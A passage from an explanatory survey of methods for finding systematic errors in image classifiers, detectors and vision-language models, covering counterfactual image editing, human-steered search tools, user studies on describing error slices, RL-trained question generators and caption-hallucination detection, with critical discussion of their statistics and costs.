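The apparent main cause shifted from size to style because style also changed the object's size in the picture, so the size setting no longer reliably matched it. A "small" object 10 pixels wide grows to 13 in the rough style, while a "large" one 12 pixels wide shrinks to 9.5 in the sketchy style. A developer who trusted this entangled result would collect images in more styles and leave the problem with size unfixed.

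Sarkar presents this as a way to detect entanglement, but it worked by comparing the faulty program with a perfect one. Someone with only the faulty program would have no reason to doubt the last column. Even the comparison is hard to interpret, because the F for shape fell by 4.1, nearly as much as the F for style rose, although neither control was supposed to affect shape. Measuring the objects in a few dozen pictures of each style would be a more direct test.

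### Telling a meaningful edit from an adversarial one

LANCE tries edits and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Other programs use the classifier's gradients to search for an edit that changes the prediction. This search is fast, but the easiest edit to find is often a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Such an adversarial edit shows that someone could attack the classifier, but it doesn't show a systematic error, because the changed pixels share no feature that a person could name.

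Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, reduce this risk by looking for a few edits that work across many images. Their method, UMO, moves images in the internal space of a generator, where a step usually changes something visible such as hair or expression. It minimises the sum of four penalties:

Loss = failure to fool the model + 10 × change in CLIP's answer + 100 × change in the image's structure + size of the edit

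The CLIP term stops the edit from changing the correct answer. When the team tested a gender classifier without this term, UMO changed the person's apparent gender. With the term, UMO removed the smile, which was the right result because the team had trained the classifier mostly on smiling men and unsmiling women. UMO then uses CLIP to match the edits to a list of attributes from GPT-4, and in this test "smiling" ranked first.

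It also ranked a planted link between eyeglasses and lipstick first. For an age classifier, it ranked the planted feature, a fringe, second to brown hair. The team argue that brown hair really does correlate with youth in the dataset, since 86% of the people with brown hair are labelled "young". They would need the figure for other hair colours to show that this is unusual.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tests for adversarial edits with a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first. If an edit changes only the first classifier's prediction, it probably exploits a quirk of that network. The table gives results for a hair-colour classifier that had learned to rely on gender. DiDAE is the paper's own method. "Repair" is the share of the remaining errors, averaged over groups, that disappeared after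 retraining on the edited images.

| Method | Uses the classifier's gradients | Flips that also fooled the second classifier | Repair | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | yes | 20% | 16% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | yes | 29% | 13% | 1.5 |
| SCE | yes | 97% | 23% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | no | 83% | 36% | 14.3 |

Most of the flips from DiME and FastDiME failed the test. SCE did best, but many of its edits added masks and odd textures to faces. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can fool every classifier trained on the same data, so an adversarial edit can still pass. They therefore give more weight to the repair score, which is measured on real photos, because training on a meaningless pattern shouldn't improve the classifier.

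That score depends on someone judging, before retraining, whether each edit changed the hair or only something irrelevant. In these tests, a classifier trained on unbiased data did this, but a developer who had such a classifier wouldn't need the repair. When people instead gave one verdict for each type of edit, the repair fell from 33% to 21% in a single run.

DiDAE uses a dictionary of directions in an embedding space, each of which should match one visual concept. It moves an image's embedding along one direction, as far as real images extend, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. To find out which concepts a classifier uses, DiDAE counts how often these edits flip the classifier's answer. A flip counts only if the classifier itself changes its answer on the decoded picture and a new embedding of that picture confirms that the right concept moved. In a test with boats, a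 direction labelled "hertfordshire" caused 309 flips in the embedding space, of which four passed these checks. For the planted feature, a jet of water, 92 of 444 flips passed.

The program also found that a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars relied partly on the tracks. Retraining raised its average accuracy over four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one group had only 28 photos, so correcting a single photo in it would add 0.9 points to that average. The "tracks" edits also often redrew the whole scene and sometimes removed the railway car. The classifier reacts to something about such scenes, but it may not be the rails.

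### Access and cost

LANCE, Dataset Interfaces, RadEdit and the diagnosis in SDRS need only the tested model's outputs, although SDRS needs the model's probabilities to calculate the loss. DiDAE also works from scores, which it uses to fit a simple copy of the classifier. UMO, DiME, FastDiME and SCE need gradients, so an auditor with black-box access can't run them on the original model.

Editing images has become cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used a commercial editor to attempt 5,079 edits in about 17 hours for 643 yuan (roughly $90), and 86.6% succeeded. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take a little over three hours and cost less than $20. If a person then spent 20 seconds comparing each of the 866 successful pairs, they would need nearly five hours. For X-rays, that person would have to be a radiologist. If drawing RadEdit's two masks took two minutes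 per image, 500 images would take another 17 hours.

Most of the work in using a simulator comes at the beginning. Vendrow and colleagues point out that 3D simulators may need a scan of each object and often produce images that don't look like photographs. A team testing a warehouse robot on 20 kinds of box could do the scanning, but a team testing a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably couldn't. DiDAE also requires work up front. Its developers provide a trained decoder for everyday photos, but a hospital would have to train or adapt one for its own images before editing any of them.

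## People who inspect the results

Most searches for systematic errors end with a person looking at pictures. That person may steer the search towards some images, name what the images in a slice have in common, or confirm that the model does worse on images that fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates forming a hypothesis from validating it, for models that read text. Its program automates part of the validation by using a language model to collect examples that match a description.

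### Steering a search with AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built AdaVision, a tool for searching five billion web images for a model's failures. It works in a loop:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching images.
2. The tested model labels them, and the user marks some of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic.
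3. AdaVision combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked images, preferably failures, and searches again. A small classifier, retrained in under a second, moves likely failures to the top.
4. When the user has finished with a topic, GPT-3 suggests others, for example by listing conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

The loop needs only black-box access and no labelled test set, because the user judges each answer.

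Forty people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision on an ImageNet classifier, Google's commercial object detector or a captioning model. Each person spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and another with a plain text search of the same images. A topic counted as a bug once the user had found ten failures in it, or eight for the detector.

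| | AdaVision | Text search only |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 28 of 40 people | 16 of 40 |
| Found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 (easy) to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

Users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. For instance, they found that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and that the classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images showing a kitchen countertop.

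However, finding ten failures doesn't show how often a model fails on a group. If the model is wrong on 25% of the group, a user will find ten mistakes in about 40 randomly chosen images. At an ordinary error rate of 5%, it would take about 200 images, but AdaVision searches for images similar to earlier failures, so users may find ten much sooner.

Gao and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on 30 topics, using 50 images per topic that users had not already seen. The classifier was wrong on 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% for plain searches such as "a photo of a banana". It was wrong on 7% to 9% of the images that matched descriptions from Domino, the clustering method covered earlier. That range excludes descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the right object, which made up 62% of the total when written one way and 33% when written another.

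Domino had far fewer images to search, though. It used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, and the classifier got about six of those wrong. Domino divided the 50 images into 25 clusters, an average of two images each. AdaVision's advantage may therefore come as much from the five billion images it searched as from the person steering it. The user study can't separate the two effects, because people steered in both rounds.

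The failures recurred on photos from a Google image search for the same topics, where the classifier was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 27% on the original collection. Retraining it on 600 images from the topics raised its accuracy on new images of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, while retraining it on 600 ordinary images of the same classes raised it to 82.5%.

A hospital would have to replace the web images with its own scans, which CLIP would probably search less well. CLIP also does poorly on descriptions that involve several relations, such as who is holding what. The user still has to start with a topic, so finding a group that nobody has thought of depends on luck or GPT-3's suggestions, which 24 of the 34 people who used them found helpful.

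### VISLIX and the snow test

In object detection, one photo can contain both correct detections and mistakes. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups individual mistakes, either missed objects or false alarms. For each mistake, it combines an embedding of the object with one of a region twice its size, then clusters the combined embeddings. Two older models, LLaVA and GPT-3.5, generate an explanation of each mistake and a summary of each cluster. The user sees a map of the mistakes and can create a new slice by drawing around part of it or typing a query.

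Six researchers and engineers who work on driver assistance each had a ten-minute tutorial and then used VISLIX for half an hour. On the map for a person detector, one of them noticed a dense patch that the clustering had not reported. It contained people with horses. Only 32% of the detections in the resulting slice were correct, compared with 61% overall.

The experts also saw that some of the car detector's apparent mistakes were labelling errors, which the program had no way to report. One explained, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." The experts rated the model-written explanations too, and Yan and colleagues looked into the ones that scored badly. According to one, a dog detector had made errors because it mistook towels and pillows for part of a dog. More likely, the detector had outlined only part of the dog, or the bedding had hidden the rest.

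Another expert wondered whether the car detector did worse in snow. The expert searched for cars in snowy weather and moved a slider until the slice contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported that 38% of the detections in the slice were correct, compared with 80% for all cars, and that the detector had found 27% of the slice's cars, compared with 78% of all cars.

This is weaker evidence against snow than it looks, because the query searched only the explanations of mistakes. VISLIX then added correct detections that lay close to those mistakes in the embedding space, and the percentages imply that there were only three. A snow-covered car that the detector found easily could have been too far from the mistakes in that space to be included. A fair test would collect every snowy photo, regardless of how the detector did on it, and then measure the detector's accuracy.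 Yan and colleagues leave searching beyond the validation set to future work. Their study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much the experts gained from the tool.

### Naming what a slice has in common

Johnson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can turn slices into correct hypotheses. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier to recognise objects in everyday photos and chose five of the objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot (which clusters the classifier's own activations) and four made of randomly chosen mistakes, for a total of 60 slices.

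Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 images per slice, with the mistakes outlined in red, and had to write one description that fitted as many of the images as possible and mark the images that matched it. Three students described each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

The researchers could test 136 of these hypotheses. For each of the other 44, they found fewer than 15 matching images. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on typical photos of the same object.

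| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. The difference between PlaneSpot and random mistakes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot was borderline (p = 0.06).

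More than a third of the hypotheses based on random mistakes were still correct. A random sample of mistakes contains many from any large group on which the model does badly, so a person can spot that group without an algorithm. This doesn't work for rare groups. In the running example, the hidden group accounts for only 0.5% of the mistakes, so a random 100 will include at least one from it about 40% of the time and two or more only about 9%. One odd picture doesn't suggest a pattern, and to see five from the group, a person would have to look through about 1,000 mistakes.

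The study was small, and all the participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning who looked at everyday objects. A radiologist might do better on X-rays, as in the chest-drain case. The statistical comparison also treats every hypothesis as independent, although each slice prompted three of them and each student wrote 12, so the reported p-values are probably too low.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

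Researchers often judge a slice by its coherence, assuming that a slice whose images clearly belong together reflects a real problem. Johnson and colleagues found no support for this assumption. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the number of matching images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods.

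As in the earlier zebra example, a method that favours mistakes can fill a slice with misclassified images from a group that the model usually gets right. Suppose the classifier in the running example has its usual 5% error rate on 2,000 photos of minivans in car parks. It misclassifies 100 of them, more than enough to fill a slice of 20. A person inspecting that slice would describe it accurately but conclude that the model fails on minivans in car parks, even though it classifies 95% of them correctly.

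The hidden group contains only 12 or 13 mistakes, too few to fill a slice of the same size. A slice for that group would have to include other images and might look less coherent than the misleading one.

The slice lacks the matching images that the classifier got right. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to search the dataset to check a description while writing it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counterexamples, because people tend to notice evidence that supports the idea they already have. Even 20 photos of minivans in car parks, chosen without regard to the model's answers, would help. The model would be expected to get about one wrong if its error rate on such photos were 5%, and about five if it were 25%.

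### Readers who disagree

All three readers gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. For one easy slice, everyone wrote that the model failed on broccoli on pizza.

Even the 25% may be too high. Two annotators judged whether pairs of descriptions meant the same thing, and the researchers counted a pair as the same if either annotator thought so. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted as the same.

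Some of the disagreement probably arises because a slice can contain more than one group of images. In an early trial, participants could describe a slice however they liked, and they often named two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group per description, so two people looking at a mixed slice could each correctly describe a different part of it.

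A team can ask several people to describe a slice and test each different answer. A single reader might describe the wrong half of a mixed slice, and nobody would test the other half. But the team must then test every extra description, which takes longer than writing it.

### What confirmation involves

The participants spent 30 to 55 minutes on 12 hypotheses, or 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per hypothesis. These times include the instructions, so describing a slice took slightly less.

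To test each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues looked through up to 80 of the photos that CLIP ranked highest. At 10 seconds per photo, that takes up to 13 minutes, about three to five times as long as writing the hypothesis. Testing all 180 hypotheses could take 40 hours. By the same estimate, writing and testing take 22 to 25 minutes per correct hypothesis with Domino, and 45 to 51 minutes with random mistakes. A method that produces better slices therefore saves most of its time during testing.

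Deciding whether a photo matches a hypothesis can be difficult. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required the photo to show a person, with food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They wrote rules like this for each hypothesis, guided by the images the participant had marked. While labelling, they didn't know which method had produced the slice or whether the model had got the photo right. Developers should take the same precaution, because someone hoping to confirm a failure may be more willing to accept a borderline photo if the model got it wrong.

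Using CLIP to find the photos also affected the classifier's measured accuracy, because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first. The classifier recognised broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli photos, but in 58% of all the broccoli photos in the test set. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with photos also selected using CLIP, and repeated the analysis in two other ways.

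| Photos of the group | Compared with | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closest to the description | CLIP's top 100 for the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| closest to the description | all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| closer to the description than to the object's name | all photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The share of all hypotheses that counted as correct ranged from 37% to 68%, depending only on how the researchers chose the photos. Domino came first each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

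The matching photos also came from the same test set as the slices, so some of the mistakes that suggested a hypothesis may also have counted as evidence for it. Photos from another source would avoid this, but finding them takes more time.

### A model that learns to ask hard questions

Since confirmation takes so long, researchers have tried giving the human tasks to other models. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use three models to search for weaknesses in vision-language models. A questioner writes questions about a photo, the tested model answers them, and a verifier judges both. The questioner learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward:

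Reward = diversity × valid × wrong − (1 − valid)

"Valid" is 1 if the verifier finds the question grammatical, self-contained, unambiguous and answerable from the photo, and "wrong" is 1 if the tested model answers incorrectly. "Diversity" is higher if the question differs from earlier ones that the model failed and if its first two words are less common. The search doesn't change the tested model and needs only its answers. It doesn't need labelled photos, because the verifier decides which answer is right.

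The diversity term prevents the questioner from repeating one successful trick. The table shows the results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,000 everyday photos. Another language model grouped the questions by the skills they require, such as reading signs or spotting damage.

| Questioner | Valid questions that the model got wrong | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
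| Trained without the diversity term | 66.7% | 108 |
| Trained with it | 47.6% | 126 |

Without the diversity term, the questioner found the most failures but kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many...". A developer who looked only at the failure rate would choose this less informative search.

These percentages don't measure the model's ordinary error rate, because the questioner is rewarded for finding questions that the model gets wrong. A high failure rate on reading signs may mean that the model reads signs badly, or that the questioner has learned to ask about the smallest and most distant ones. Someone would have to test the model on ordinary questions about signs to tell which. A slice full of mistakes can mislead in the same way when it comes from a group on which the model does well.

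Jain, Yang and colleagues checked the results with Gemini 3 Flash, a model that had played no part in the training. They then asked crowdworkers to judge a sample, with five people per question. The crowdworkers agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 judgements about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 judgements about whether the answer was wrong.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because Gemini rated about 83% of the questions valid, and two judges who each approved 83% at random would agree about 72% of the time. Answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong, so random judges would agree on them about half the time, which makes the 75% agreement better evidence. These comparisons assume that the sampled questions were typical. The researchers also report that the human judgements support their finding that the method exposes more failures than the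 other methods.

One question they present as a success asks for a traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Compass directions have no obvious meaning in a photo unless the reader treats the top as north. The rules require an unambiguous answer, but a person might reject this question as unclear.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to write questions for a much smaller model meant for phones, grade the answers and keep a list of weaknesses. People supplied the first entries, but the larger model rewrote every one and added new categories, such as garbled arithmetic. In all four areas tested, training on examples aimed at the diagnosed weaknesses improved the small model more than training on the same amount of general data. That is good evidence that the diagnosis is useful as a whole, but an individual entry could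 still be wrong, because the model that wrote the list also graded the answers it was based on.

### Systematic errors in captions

A captioning model can mention something that isn't in the picture. If it does so mainly when another feature is present, the error is systematic. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes X-ray reports and wrongly mentions an enlarged heart when the patient has a pacemaker.

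The program Symbal searches a collection of images and captions in two stages. It first splits the captions into sentences, groups similar ones, and uses a vision-language model to measure how well each group fits its images. A language model then names the claim in the worst-fitting group, such as "enlarged heart". In the second stage, Symbal clusters the images whose captions contain that claim and names what the images in the worst-fitting cluster have in common. It doesn't need access to the captioning model or any correct captions.

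Varma and colleagues tested this on 420 datasets, each with one planted error, such as mentions of a handbag in captions for pictures of buses. Symbal found both halves of the error in 63.8% of the datasets when it could make five guesses at each half. When language models were given a sample of the captions directly, the best one found both halves in 17.1%. The table shows how often each stage succeeded without correct captions for comparison.

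| | False claim found | Associated feature found |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos | 94.2% | 69.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 75.0% | 36.7% |

The X-ray figures rose to 95.0% and 53.3% when radiologists' reports were available for comparison. A hospital could therefore expect useful hints about which claims to distrust, but it would often need a clinician to work out when the errors occur.

Varma and colleagues used automatic labels to check Symbal's findings on real models, whose captions contained no planted errors. One finding was that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, tended to mention nonexistent handbags in pictures with buses. To test this, the team used an object detector to label the pictures with buses and a vision-language model to label the false mentions of handbags. These false mentions were 3.1 times as likely when there was a bus. The researchers also looked at examples themselves and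 report that the automatic labels agree closely with people's judgements.

This confirms an association, but the bus may only be a sign of a busy street. Comparing streets with and without buses would help to separate the effect of the bus from that of the busy street. In another collection, captions were 17.2 times as likely to falsely mention a white tablecloth when the picture contained a table. That ratio is less informative, because a captioning model has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. A developer could better judge how serious the problem is from the share of table pictures whose captions falsely mention a tablecloth.

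The same model scored the captions during the search and later marked the false handbags. If it tends to overlook small handbags in crowded streets, it could have produced the finding and then confirmed it. A person could check 50 handbag captions with a bus and 50 without in about half an hour, at 20 seconds each.

### Checking a model's verdicts by hand

A modest error rate in the judging model can make a tested model appear to have a systematic failure that it doesn't have. Suppose the tested model gives 1,000 answers about one group and gets 50 wrong, an ordinary error rate of 5%. If the judge is right 90% of the time, it will flag 45 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The measured error rate will be 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

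At 20 seconds per answer, a person can recheck the 140 flagged answers and remove the 95 false alarms in about 47 minutes. Checking all 1,000 answers would take about five and a half hours. Rechecking only the flagged answers misses the five mistakes that the judge accepted. This hardly matters if such misses are rare, but it matters more if the judge and the tested model tend to make the same mistakes. Rechecking 100 of the accepted answers as well would take another half hour and could reveal these shared mistakes if there are many.

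People also have to decide what counts as a mistake. Gao and colleagues told the users who tested the captioning model to imagine it served people with visual impairments, and to ignore errors in colour and number. A company that used the same model to count stock would need to treat those errors as mistakes.
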